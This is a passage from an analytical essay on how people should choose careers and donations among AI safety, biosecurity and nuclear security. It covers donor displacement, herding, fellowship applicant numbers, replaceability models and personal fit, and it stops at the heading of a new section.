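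The same issue affects when to give. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who directs the pathogen-detection group SecureBio Detection, expected large donations from Anthropic's staff and concluded that his own dollars were worth more if he gave them before those donations arrived. His reasoning holds as long as most other donors wait. If they all give early too, charities get a glut of money this year and early donations lose their advantage.

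Going against the crowd can be evidence that someone knows something others don't. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a town where most diners are tourists and a few are locals. A person who sees two others choose a restaurant and still walks past it is probably a local. By the same logic, a respected AI safety researcher who leaves for nuclear work probably knows something. A nuclear specialist who stays in nuclear work reveals much less, since staying is the easy choice whatever they believe.

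### When one donor's gift replaces another's

Donors have to allow for a more direct reaction, donor displacement, in which one donor's gift leads another to give less. Suppose a policy group needs $5 million and a large funder is willing to pay all of it. A smaller donor then gives $1 million, so the large funder gives only $4 million. The group's budget is the same as it would have been without the smaller gift, which has in effect freed $1 million for the large funder to spend on its next choice.

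If d is the share of a gift that another donor withdraws, the good done per dollar is:

$$(1-d)\,V_{\text{group}}+d\,V_{\text{next}}$$

V_group is the value of an extra dollar to the group, V_next is its value in the other donor's next-best use, and d is the share of the dollar that the other donor shifts to that use in response. If V_group is 3, V_next is 1 and d is 0.8, a dollar does 1.4 units of good instead of 3. The share can also be negative. If an outside dollar lets the large funder add one of its own, d is −1 and the outside dollar does 5 units of good.

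A donation to one field can displace another funder's money into a different field. A funder might support both AI safety and biosecurity and keep total spending at the best split, three to one in favor of AI safety. If a donor gives $10 million to AI safety, the funder moves $2.5 million of its own money to biosecurity. If the donor gives the $10 million to biosecurity, the funder moves $7.5 million to AI safety. Either way, AI safety ends up with $7.5 million more and biosecurity with $2.5 million more, so the donor's choice of field makes no difference.

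No real funder adjusts this exactly, and nobody seems to have measured d for any of the three fields. But Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety and biosecurity through one team, so some displacement between them is likely. Displacement is probably lower in nuclear work, which gets little from the funders that dominate the other two fields. If the estimate of $35 million a year is right, other donors replaced only about a fifth of the $15 million that MacArthur used to give, so they are unlikely to withdraw much in response to a small new donor.

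A donor can often find out what a large funder would do without the donor's gift by asking it. The answer is more useful before the donor has promised the money, because a funder that knows a gift is coming has a reason to give less.

### One adviser and one funder

One reason career choices in AI safety are likely to be correlated is the influence of 80,000 Hours. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but gave advice across many fields until 2025, when it decided to concentrate on AI. Its staff thought that AGI could plausibly arrive soon, that people had limited time to influence it before governments settled laws and norms, and that the organisation had too few researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else. It now judges new work by how much it would help AI go better, which still includes biosecurity where AI raises the risk. Its job board lists other roles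 but sets a higher bar for them.

On the EA Forum, a reader of the announcement replied that 80,000 Hours should have launched its AI work as a separate organisation, because smaller projects couldn't quickly replace an adviser with thirteen years of experience and public trust. The reader added that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs its experienced nuclear and biosecurity experts to do their best work now. A staff member answered that work on those risks remained important, and that the decision was only about where "our next marginal efforts" should go.

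This is a good answer for the organisation's own staff. But the organisation also influences its readers, and there may be enough of them to change the size of fields that employ only a few thousand people each. When advising that many people, how best to divide them among the fields matters more than the best use of the next staff member. 80,000 Hours partly addressed this by inviting others to set up career advice for biosecurity and nuclear security. If nobody does, newcomers will hear much more about one field than about the others.

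Another critic thought 80,000 Hours was treating the comparison of causes as finished. Koehler replied for the organisation that people and organisations have always had to aim at intermediate goals on the way to doing good. That is true, but such goals need checking from time to time. A forum user, untanglerfish, proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to return to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated level or models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation has said only that it will look for signs that the strategy is failing and that its threshold for changing course is fairly high.

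Funding is also concentrated. In early 2025 Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Coefficient Giving, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budget from it. When Good Ventures stopped supporting certain kinds of work, including research on whether AI systems could be sentient and many think tanks outside the US, those groups had few other funders to turn to. If a worker sees plenty of jobs in one area and none in another, the difference may reflect a single funder's judgment.

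A simple measure of funding concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the donors' squared shares. If one donor gives half the money and ten others give 5% each, the result is 3.6, so funding is as concentrated as if the field had fewer than four equal donors. If the ten all follow the large donor's recommendations, the field effectively has one donor.

Anthropic's staff could become independent donors. But Transformer warns of groupthink, because many of the non-profits that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who share its staff's outlook. It also says new donors can correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots only if they don't let it decide for them.

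### Herding or shared evidence

People also agree because the evidence is good. In Bikhchandani and his co-authors' model, people who can read each other's research behave as uniformly as people in a cascade, but they are nearly always right. So the fact that many people work on AI safety doesn't prove that they are herding. The danger from AI has become easier to see since 2025, and some people who now worry about it, such as Dylan Matthews, dismissed it for years.

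The way people reached their view is more informative than how many of them hold it.

| Question | Answer that points to shared evidence | Answer that points to herding |
|---|---|---|
| Where did people get their view? | People with different training and different friends reached it separately | Most of them trace it to the same few advisers, books or funders |
| Do newcomers react to crowding? | Some choose other fields as AI safety grows, and can say why | They keep coming at the same rate whatever the figures show |
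| Do private rankings match public ones? | Anonymous surveys agree with what people publish | People admit to more doubt when nobody can identify them |
| What do the best-informed dissenters think? | They disagree about values or about a few known facts | They know things that the majority has never considered |
| Does new evidence change what people do? | They named in advance what would change their minds, and it did | The reasons change and the conclusion stays the same |

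Advisers and funders could answer the third question with little effort. Banerjee found that a large enough group can do better if its early choosers can't see one another's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so that junior judges voted before they knew what their seniors thought. A career adviser could get a similar effect by asking all clients to rank the three fields before giving them anything to read, then publishing the results.

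Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' announcement of its AGI strategy said that AGI was plausible by 2030. It now says "within the next decade", and the staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though they give neither period more than a 50% chance. The organisation was open about the revision but didn't change its strategy, which is reasonable if AGI in 2034 still calls for most of the same work today. But it hasn't said how much later the date would have to move before it went back to advising on nuclear war and pandemics in their own right.

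## How to read applicant numbers and vacancies

Workers can look at who applies for jobs in a field to estimate how many others are about to choose it. AI safety fellowships now turn away most of their applicants, which might seem to suggest that the field has too many junior people while nuclear and biosecurity employers struggle to fill posts. If both are true, many newcomers should look outside AI safety even if the average AI safety job does more good.

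### Applicants per place

MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, publishes the most detailed figures. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for the summer 2026 cohort, up from 1,454 a year earlier. MATS made about 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applications.

Competition for places at MATS has grown a lot since 2022, when it first opened applications and accepted a third of applicants. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of the people who started an application (one in 23) and about 7% of those who finished every stage (one in 14). The 2026 acceptance rate falls between those two, and MATS redesigned its application process that year, so competition may have risen or fallen since 2025.

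Acceptance rates at other programmes vary widely. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* says that many AI safety programmes accept between 1% and 5% of applicants. Pivotal put the rate for its own research fellowship at 3.5%, and more recently at about 3%. SPAR, a remote part-time programme that matches people with research mentors, accepted between 13% and 33% of its autumn 2025 applicants, depending on how many projects they applied to.

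The largest number comes from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), whose *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reports more than 3,700 applicants for its AI policy fellowship. That would be 185 applicants per place if there were 20 places, or 74 if there were 50. But the advert, *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, describes a part-time, five-month role with a $5,000 stipend. People can apply for that without planning to leave their jobs, so the figure measures interest in AI policy more than readiness to change career.

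| Route | Applicants per place |
|---|---|
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 3 to 8 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 18 |
| Pivotal | 29 to 33 |
| FAS, autumn 2026 | 74 to 185, if it has 50 or 20 places |

For the other main routes, results for past fellows are easier to find than applicant numbers. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its Fellows programme since early 2025, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that between a quarter and a half of earlier cohorts received full-time offers from Anthropic. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety. The comparison lacks applicant totals for these two programmes, for LASR Labs in London and for the fellowships at GovAI, a research organisation for AI governance.

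These results count against the strong claim that AI safety has more junior people than it can use, because most trained newcomers don't struggle to find work. The programmes do pick people who might have found jobs without help, and funders have been paying for many new posts. Still, the main difficulty seems to be getting into training, and the field hires most of those who complete it.

### Why the queue is shorter than it looks

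The same person often applies to several programmes. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) described applying to several for the same winter, including MARS, which resembles SPAR, and Astra, which made an offer. Suppose 2,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, which have 100 places each. Every programme reports 20 applicants per place, but there are only four people per place across the five.

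SPAR's figures show the same effect within one programme. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of a place, and those who applied to between six and ten had a 33% chance. If every application had the same independent chance of success, about half of the second group would have got in. Some people probably get rejected by every project they apply to, while others could have had places on several.

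Many applicants are also not close competitors. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS used a language model to remove people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then scored the rest and sent about 600 to the mentors. The last round had five people per place.

Prestigious fellowships often have many applicants per place. NASA's Hubble fellowships in astrophysics attracted more than 650 applicants for 24 places, or about 27 per place, according to the Space Telescope Science Institute's release *NASA Awards Astrophysics Postdoctoral Fellowships for 2026* (2026). That is a higher ratio than MATS has. Some of the growth in AI safety applications also comes from the programmes' own advertising. Under Pivotal's post, one participant guessed that acceptance rates had stayed roughly constant for two years because places had grown with demand, and noted that Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to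 38 in 2025.

MATS thinks its applicants are slowly shifting towards people with fewer formal qualifications, but its own table gives little support for this. Over four cohorts, the share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28%, and the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share then dropped to 8% in summer 2026, but the shares for that cohort add up to only 75%, so the missing quarter may include many of the applicants with doctorates.

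### What one more applicant adds

Suppose an employer has one post and can see exactly how good each applicant would be, and that quality follows an exponential distribution, in which most people are below average and a few are far above it. If n people have applied, one more applicant changes who is hired only if they are the best of the n + 1, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1).

When that happens, the improvement doesn't depend on how good the previous best was. An exponential distribution has the unusual property that people who pass any given level exceed it, on average, by the average quality of the whole pool. Calling that average μ:

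$$\text{expected gain from one more applicant}=\frac{\mu}{n+1}$$

The first applicant adds the full average quality, the eleventh adds 1/11 of it, and the 101st adds 1/101.

The formula extends to a programme with k places, where one more applicant adds kμ/(n + 1), which is almost exactly the acceptance rate multiplied by the average quality. For MATS in summer 2026, an extra applicant of unknown ability therefore added about 5% of what an average applicant would do in the programme. Someone who knew they would reach the last round of 600 added about 20%.

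The result depends on the shape of the distribution. The table gives the gain from one more applicant as a fraction of average quality.

| How quality varies | After 10 applicants | After 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, from zero to twice the average | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| Exponentially | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| By a power law with exponent 2, where a few people are far ahead of the rest | 0.14 | 0.044 |

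The hundred-and-first applicant adds almost no value in a job that many people can do about equally well, but over 200 times as much in a job where a few people do most of the good. These figures are for a random person, and someone with good evidence that they are far better than average should expect to add more.

The chance of getting in matters most before a person applies, but once they have an offer, the calculation depends on how much better they are than the next person in line. In the exponential model, the 120 people MATS accepts would average 3.9 times the quality of a typical applicant, and the best person it turns away would be at 2.9. An average fellow therefore adds 1 unit out of 3.9, so replaceability is about 74%.

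### Noisy selection

Employers can't tell exactly how good each applicant would be. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared application data from three cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows for skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. The samples were small (55 to 67 fellows each), and MATS concludes that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

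These percentages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. In a simple linear model, the benefit of picking the highest scorer shrinks in proportion to the correlation, so an extra applicant to MATS would add between 1.5% and 3% of average quality instead of 5%. The true reduction is probably smaller, because MATS could only rate the people it had accepted, and a test that separates strong applicants from weak ones can look useless when only strong applicants are compared.

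The same caution applies to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, which found almost no correlation (0.05) between application scores and marks on a later take-home test that Anthropic had designed. Only 87 people took the test, all of them already selected. Fourteen people had failed the scoring stage but had trained with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and mentors ranked 57% of them as worth accepting. Most of those rankings came from Nanda's own separate process, so they don't prove that the scoring was wrong, but they do show that a rejection at that stage is weak evidence of whether an experienced researcher would want to work with someone.

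Noise in selection makes a random extra applicant less useful, because the programme may not notice a good one, but it makes a strong applicant less replaceable. With perfect selection, a fellow three times as good as the average MATS applicant would just pass the cut-off of 2.9, and would add only 0.1 times an average applicant's value by taking a place. If MATS chose by lottery, the next person in line would be average, and the same fellow would add twice that value.

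### New places and other jobs

The calculation treats the number of places as fixed. People who found organisations, take on trainees or raise money create places, and an extra place is worth far more than an extra applicant when there are many applicants per place. In the exponential model, a 121st place at MATS would go to someone with 2.9 times the average quality, while a 2,211th applicant would add 0.05 times the average. One more place is worth about as much as 54 more applicants, before counting its cost. MATS (2026) is adding places by moving from two cohorts a year to three, and has opened a track for people who want to start or build organisations.

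Rejected applicants also go on to do other things. Suppose you take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else, and q is how much good each of you would do in it, while a is how much good each would do in the best alternative:

$$\text{net gain}=(q_{you}-q_{next})+a_{next}-a_{you}$$

If you would do 4 units of good in the job and the next person would do 3, you seem to add 1 by taking it. But if you give up other work worth 2.5 and the next person finds other work worth 2, the net gain is 0.5. If the next person finds nothing useful to do, taking the job makes things worse by 1.5.

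Applicant numbers and vacancies don't show what the next applicant in line would do if a newcomer took the place. When the acceptance rate at MATS was about 15%, Ryan Kidd, one of its co-directors, wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options. If that is still true, displacing them wastes talent, and a newcomer with a good job elsewhere has more reason to stay in it. If most rejected applicants find useful work in AI companies or universities, little is lost by displacing them.

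Applying also takes time. yeedrag spent 17.5 hours on the Astra application, including a seven-hour work test. If all 18 applicants for a typical place at MATS spent that long, the total would be about eight working weeks. Most drop out earlier, so this is an upper limit.

### The shortage of experienced people

While junior programmes were turning people away, Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its 2026 grant-maker jobs to 24 May because too few people had applied. It says it routinely hires fewer people than planned, and that when a strong candidate declines, the job often goes unfilled. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) lists the roles most in demand as operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who work with policymakers. By the calculation above, an extra suitable applicant for a job with two other candidates adds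 a third of the average quality, about six times as much as one more person in a queue of 18.

The mismatch has existed for some time. After more than 25 conversations with senior people in early 2024, Todd wrote that an influx of junior people had plausibly made mentoring and management the biggest bottleneck again. He also heard that people who can "practically get stuff done" were still scarce. But he noticed former leaders returning to hands-on work, and Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio guessed that this was possible because the shortage of managers had eased.

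MATS isn't short of people willing to mentor, which complicates the view that mentors are scarce. It accepted everyone who offered in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. It may still be short of good mentors, or of money and staff to support them. In summer 2026 it had 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Programmes can also manage with fewer mentors, as LASR Labs (2026) does by putting people in teams of three or four under one experienced supervisor.

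The supply of managers is harder to increase. If all three yearly MATS cohorts are as large as the summer one and 80% of fellows stay in the field, MATS alone will add about 290 people a year. At one manager for every six people, they would need nearly 50 new managers a year. The field had only about 400 workers in 2022, so few people can have long experience in it, and many of those managers will have to come from other fields for the next few years.

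"Senior" can mean several things, however. Coefficient Giving's staff say they have hired several grant-makers straight from university who were soon directing large sums, but that the number they can take on depends on having experienced managers. A reader replied that the recruits they named had all been to Harvard or Oxford. Another said he had stopped urging friends to apply for such jobs, because organisations plead for more people and then reject thousands of capable ones. Adverts that state the required experience plainly would save applicants' time and make applicant numbers easier to interpret.

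### Empty posts and unfunded posts

The other half of the claim, that nuclear and biosecurity employers can't fill their posts, is untested because we lack comparable figures for vacancy rates, hiring times, staff ages and layoffs at the agencies, laboratories and non-profits in these fields. Even good vacancy figures would need careful reading, because an empty post can mean two different things.

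Suppose an agency has 100 approved posts, enough money for 85 salaries, and 80 staff. Its official vacancy rate is 20%, but however many good people apply, it can fill only five of the 20 vacancies. To fill the other 15, it would need more money from a donor or legislature.

Other signs of a labour shortage are just as ambiguous. Hiring for secret work takes months because of security checks, even when there are plenty of applicants. A workforce close to retirement will create openings only if the employer replaces those who leave. Layoffs push experienced specialists onto the job market, so newcomers then face stronger competition, even if the lost work was valuable.

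Private nuclear work appears to be short of money. The Carnegie-backed consortium had about 41 applications for each grant in its first round, compared with 18 for each place at MATS. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because the consortium's applicants were proposing projects and MATS is a fellowship. All private funding for the field would pay for only about 117 people. Someone who trains for one of these jobs will mostly compete for a salary that another specialist would have received, unless they bring in new money.

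Government nuclear work could be different. Laboratories and inspectorates employ thousands of people, and some of their posts need rare skills, so a qualified applicant might add a lot. But an agency may leave posts empty to save cash when its members pay late, as the IAEA's do. From outside, these vacancies would look like a shortage of qualified inspectors.

Biosecurity probably has both problems. Private funding is growing fast, and new organisations need founders and managers quickly, while American cuts to vaccine and outbreak programmes have probably left experienced scientists looking for work. So a generalist who can run an organisation may be harder to find than a vaccine researcher. The supply of newcomers is also about to grow, because MATS has opened a biosecurity track.

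A worker can get better evidence than any of this by asking employers how many funded posts are open now and how many suitable people applied for the last one. The worker can then use the answers in the replaceability formula. If an average worker does three times as much good in AI safety as in nuclear work, an extra applicant for an AI safety post with 100 applicants does about as much good as one for a nuclear post with 33. If the nuclear post has only four applicants, applying there does nearly seven times as much good as applying for the AI safety post.

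## How to weigh personal fit and comparative advantage

The ranking of jobs for an average worker can be wrong for a particular person, because people differ in how productive they would be in each field. Personal fit describes how productive one person would be in each field. Comparative advantage applies to a group and helps to decide which member should take which job.

### Fit as a multiplier

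Personal fit is a ratio, which 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines over the long run, so it multiplies the value of the job:

$$\text{good done by this person}=\text{good done by an average worker}\times\text{personal fit}$$

Suppose the next average worker does twice as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity. Someone has a fit of 0.5 in AI safety and 1.5 in biosecurity, where 1 is average. Their fit is three times as high in biosecurity, so they do 3/2 = 1.5 times as much good there. A person does more good in another field when their fit there, divided by their fit in AI safety, is larger than AI safety's lead for an average worker.

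If the estimates for private dollars also hold for workers, they suggest how large that ratio has to be. With Ord's risk figures and an η between 0.5 and 1, AI safety has 0.45 to 1.2 times the marginal value of biosecurity, so a biosecurity specialist needs at most a 20% better fit there to justify staying. A nuclear specialist would have to be between 3 and 17 times as productive in nuclear work as in AI safety to justify staying. With Cotra's estimates and logarithmic returns, the threshold for biosecurity is between 1 and 4.5.

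Personal fit depends more on the job than on the field. Someone who runs an office well would probably run one about equally well at an AI institute or a pandemic charity. The ratio of their fit in the two fields is close to 1, so they should follow the marginal values. A virologist who can't program has a much higher ratio and more reason to ignore the marginal values.

Judging fit over the long run is misleading when there is a deadline. If the best chance to influence AI falls within the next five years, a physicist who would need four years to become good at alignment research should compare their productivity in the two fields over those five years. That comparison will favour physics more than a lifetime average would.

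### How much people differ

Large fit ratios are plausible only if people's output varies a lot. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* collects evidence on this from several disciplines. The table shows the output of someone near the top as a multiple of the median person's.

| Measure of output | Better than 90% of people | Better than 99% of people |
|---|---|---|
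| Citations over a scientist's career | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Papers over a scientist's career | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Jobs of medium complexity, such as cook | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 1.2 | 1.4 |

If citations measured the good a researcher does, a nuclear researcher in the top 10% who would be at the median in AI safety could barely reach the threefold threshold. Even one in the top 1% would fall far short of the seventeenfold threshold.

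Citations probably exaggerate the differences, because scientists tend to cite papers that others already cite. The science figures also come from a model fitted to physicists with careers of at least 20 years, so they leave out everyone who gave up early. The model treats the citations to each paper as the scientist's ability multiplied by luck. Luck matters more than ability for any single paper, but it mostly averages out over a career. Ability varies less than total citations. The top 10% have at least 1.8 times the median ability, and the top 1% at least 2.9 times.

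*How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' current career guide, cites an older study of leaders in many fields, in which the top 10% made about half of all contributions. The shares are lower in Daniel and Todd's data on long-career scientists, where the top 10% receive 34% of citations and write 24% of papers. Concentration is far greater among start-up founders, and about 1% of those in one well-known programme hold over 80% of the total equity. Because these figures differ so much by profession, a figure for founders doesn't justify a career in arms control.

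Policy work has no equivalent of the citation count, and it isn't among the occupations Daniel and Todd list. The closest are complex jobs such as lawyer or physician, where the standard deviation of output is about 48% of the average, compared with 32% for medium-complexity jobs. The study behind these numbers found that output in complex jobs doesn't follow a bell curve, but assuming one gives a rough estimate that someone better than 90% of their colleagues produces about 1.6 times the average.

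Performance may vary more in some policy jobs, because getting a rule adopted can require ten steps to go right, from finding a sponsor to surviving the final edit. An advocate with a 95% chance at each step succeeds 60% of the time, and one with a 90% chance succeeds 35% of the time, so a small difference in skill produces 1.7 times as many successes.

80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), which summarizes the same review, suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a researcher's expected output several times. The differences in the review's own figures are smaller: researchers at the 90th percentile have about 1.5 times as many citations as those at the 80th, and those at the 95th have about twice as many.

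### How well anyone can predict it

A worker choosing a field needs to know how productive they will be in it, but even employers who know a job well predict this poorly. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed a century of research on hiring tests and found that earlier reviews had overcorrected their results and so overstated how well many tests work. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers questions about the same traits, predicted later performance best, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for samples of real work, 0.24 for matching people's interests to jobs, 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience.

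The figure for experience means that specialists can't rely on twenty years in a field as proof of fit, because years alone do little to distinguish a good nuclear analyst from a mediocre one. The figure compares applicants for the same job, so it doesn't mean that a newcomer would do as well as a veteran.

The multiplier is smaller when performance is hard to predict. Suppose a test that correlates 0.42 with performance puts someone in the top 10%, and that output varies as much as scientists' citations do. A person who really was at the 90th percentile would produce about 2.1 times the average, but someone the test put there should expect to produce only about 1.5 times the average, because some of the high score is luck. If the same kind of test rated them average for AI safety, the expected ratio of their output in the two fields would be about 1.6, which is too low to outweigh a twofold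 lead for AI safety.

A ratio of 3 therefore needs stronger evidence than a good interview. For scientists, a record of early papers can provide it, since it predicts later citations fairly well. In mathematics, even school results help. Each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad is associated with 4.5% more citations later, so ten extra points would go with about 55% more. Obvious mismatches can also produce high ratios, which the hiring studies would mostly miss because they cover people who thought they were suitable enough to apply.

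However, a strong record in one job may not carry over to another. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to drop in the rankings after another firm poached them, which suggests that their old colleagues had contributed to their success.

### Ana, Ben and the two posts

Personal fit is a comparison of one person's options. Suppose instead that two people, Ana and Ben, could each fill a post in AI safety or biosecurity, and that each field has one post.

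| | Good done in AI safety | Good done in biosecurity | Lost by choosing biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Ana is better than Ben at both jobs and better at AI safety than at biosecurity. If she takes the AI post and Ben takes the biosecurity post, together they do 12 units of good. If they swap, they do 14, because working on biosecurity instead of AI safety reduces Ana's impact less than Ben's.

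When each person must fill a whole post, who should go where depends on how many units of good each would lose by switching posts. Textbooks often compare ratios instead, which suits people who can divide their hours freely. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* has an example where the two methods give different answers. Carlie would do 2 units of good in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would do 1 or 4. Carlie is twice as good as Dave at research but only 1.75 times as good at outreach, so comparing ratios would put her in research. But Carlie in outreach and Dave in research would do 8 units in total, while the reverse would do 6.

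Ana's sacrifice makes sense only under certain conditions, and each can fail.

The benefit of Ana taking the biosecurity post depends on Ben taking the AI post. If he doesn't apply and the AI post stays empty, the total is 8. If Ben would certainly take the biosecurity post when Ana went into AI safety, then choosing biosecurity herself raises the expected total only if the chance that he fills the AI post is above two thirds.

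**The number of posts has to be limited.** If the AI employer can hire both people and the second hire is as useful as the first, both should work there, where they would do 16 units in total. This remains the better plan as long as the second hire is worth more than two thirds of the first.

**The estimates have to be roughly right.** The better arrangement leads by 2 units, so an error of 2 in any one of the four numbers can remove the advantage. For Ana's biosecurity figure, that is an error of 25%. Hiring tests predict performance badly, so errors of that size must be common.

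The limit on posts matters most in small teams. In a field of 1,500 people with logarithmic returns, the next worker adds 99.9% as much value as the one before, so nobody needs to step aside and each person can multiply marginal value by fit. Ana and Ben's situation is more like that of a think tank that needs one director and one head of research, or an AI institute with money for a single expert on biological weapons.

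Two people who disagree about priorities can also gain by dividing the work, even when the number of jobs is not limited. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* considers cases where each person's skills suit the cause the other favours. Say Maya values a unit of AI safety work four times as highly as a unit of biosecurity work, but would do 3 units in biosecurity and only 1 in AI safety. Theo has the opposite values and skills. Each counts the total as 5 if both work on their favourite cause, and as 15 if they swap. Acting alone, Maya would stay in AI safety, because she values her work there at 4 and her work in biosecurity at 3. The swap therefore depends on her trusting Theo to switch too.

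### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours gives personal fit a lot of weight. It advises finding several high-impact paths and then usually choosing the one that suits you best, and says it would never recommend a high-impact job that someone would do badly. It holds that fit also multiplies career capital, because people who excel gain a reputation and useful contacts.

It is more cautious about comparative advantage. Its article on the subject, which it describes as research notes, concludes that the idea deserves some weight in effective altruism, because the movement has an unusual mix of skills and its members do respond to one another. But it suggests starting with the job in which you would do the most good if nobody reacted to your choice, and adjusting only as far as the evidence allows. It gives several reasons:

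- The job that is best for the group is often also the one with the best individual fit.
- Working out a comparative advantage means knowing how well everyone else would do in every job they might take.
- People may not respond, either because they haven't heard what the group needs or because they disagree about it.
- In a large group, one more person hardly changes the value of the next.

*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* is more critical, arguing that cases like Ana and Ben's are rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. The arithmetic supports this for whole fields, but less so for a small organisation.

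80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* puts more emphasis on the group. It gives the example of a doctor who thinks AI is the more pressing risk. Looking only at their own options, the doctor might retrain in machine learning or earn money to donate. But a community that cares about both risks also needs people who understand disease, and a doctor is among the members best placed to fill that role. Gregory Lewis, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of biological risks, chose the field partly for this reason. The article's guess is that an ideal community would put about 40% of its people into its top problem and 23% into the next one or two, though it warns that these shares could easily change by 10 points. If that is roughly right, most members should work on something other than the top problem, and people already trained for those other problems are the obvious candidates.

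These views on comparative advantage seem to have changed little since 2025. In May 2026 the main article still included the hope that a 2019 survey would show which skills the community had. Its list of common skills, which includes software engineering and philosophy, may be just as old. The advice on fit has changed more. 80,000 Hours stopped updating its older article in 2023. In the guide that replaced it, the highest correlation between a hiring test and performance is 0.42, down from about 0.65, following Sackett and colleagues. The guide's formula for a good career includes personal fit but has no separate term for a person's fit relative to the rest of a community.

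### When "I'm a better fit here" is the answer you wanted

Fit is hard to measure, and the person estimating it usually already prefers one option. *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* (Joris, 2024) describes meeting newcomers to effective altruism who planned to work on climate change or gender equality. They had studied the subject and felt motivated, so they concluded that their fit was excellent and that this must be the best thing they could do. Joris thought many of them had overestimated their fit or underestimated how much causes differ, and that some cared more about their cause than about doing the most good. He advised people to find the high-impact options first and then consider fit.

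A commenter explained that personal fit is easy to abuse because it is imprecise, it depends on many other things, and each person can claim special knowledge of their own abilities. If AI safety is twice as valuable as biosecurity before accounting for fit, a biosecurity specialist who wants to stay in their field only needs to believe they are 2.5 times better suited to it, and nobody can easily prove them wrong.

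Others defended the newcomers. One pointed out that motivation is part of fit, since people who move into AI safety out of duty must compete with people fascinated by it. Another observed that people who work on interpretability because they already liked it rarely face this criticism. This matters for anyone using the counterweight argument. A nuclear analyst may have friends and twenty years of identity tied to the field, but a programmer who discovers a superb fit with AI safety has reached an equally convenient conclusion, and one that brings a higher salary.

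The best protection against a biased estimate of personal fit is to work out the break-even ratio first. Suppose a nuclear specialist accepts that AI safety work is three times as valuable at equal productivity. The specialist can write down that staying requires being three times as productive in nuclear work, then look for evidence of that. This leaves less room for bias than a general feeling of suitability. The evidence also has to come from tests that could favor switching. Praise from colleagues in nuclear policy, for example, doesn't show how well the specialist would do in AI policy.

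80,000 Hours recommends starting with the quickest tests, which are a few hours of reading, then conversations with people in the field, then a project of one to four weeks, before considering a placement or degree lasting two months to two years. It suggests stopping when the best guess no longer changes. Someone who hopes to stay where they are needs a safeguard, because their guess may stay the same whatever the tests show. Deciding in advance which result would lead them to move, and telling a friend, makes it harder to explain that result away.

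A trial project should compare the newcomer with other newcomers. After a month, even a talented biosecurity specialist will be worse at AI evaluations than people who do them for a living, so their rate of improvement is more informative than the quality of their work. A trial can also show that a fashionable option is a poor fit. *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* is an account by someone who tried AI research engineering and decided that they lacked the attention to detail needed to be outstanding at it, or at research science. They moved to philosophy and came to put much more weight on fit than 80,000 Hours does.

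Outside assessments help if the assessors have hired people for similar work and have no stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours advises averaging at least five assessments. If each assessor's opinion correlated 0.4 with performance and their errors were independent, the average of five would correlate about 0.7. Assessors who know each other or read the same CV will share some errors, so the real gain is smaller.

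An employer can also value a person in money by naming the yearly donation it would find as useful as hiring them. To compare these values across fields, the worker has to adjust for how much good a dollar does in each. Suppose an AI safety group names $300,000 and a biosecurity group names $200,000. With Ord's estimates and logarithmic returns, a private dollar does about 2.2 times as much good in biosecurity, so the biosecurity job is worth about 1.5 times as much. These figures don't account for replaceability.

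Job offers are the most convincing test of personal fit because a bad hire hurts the employer, but an offer is stronger evidence than a rejection. Suppose a nuclear specialist thinks there is a 30% chance that she would be strong in AI policy, and that strong applicants get an offer 40% of the time and others 5%. An offer raises her estimate to 77%, while a rejection lowers it only to 21%. Someone who wants to stay in nuclear work could apply once, half-heartedly, and treat the rejection as proof that she is a poor fit. Four serious applications without an offer would lower the estimate to about 6% if the employers judged her independently, which would be a reasonable basis for staying.

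## How to price a move into AI for a nuclear or biosecurity specialist

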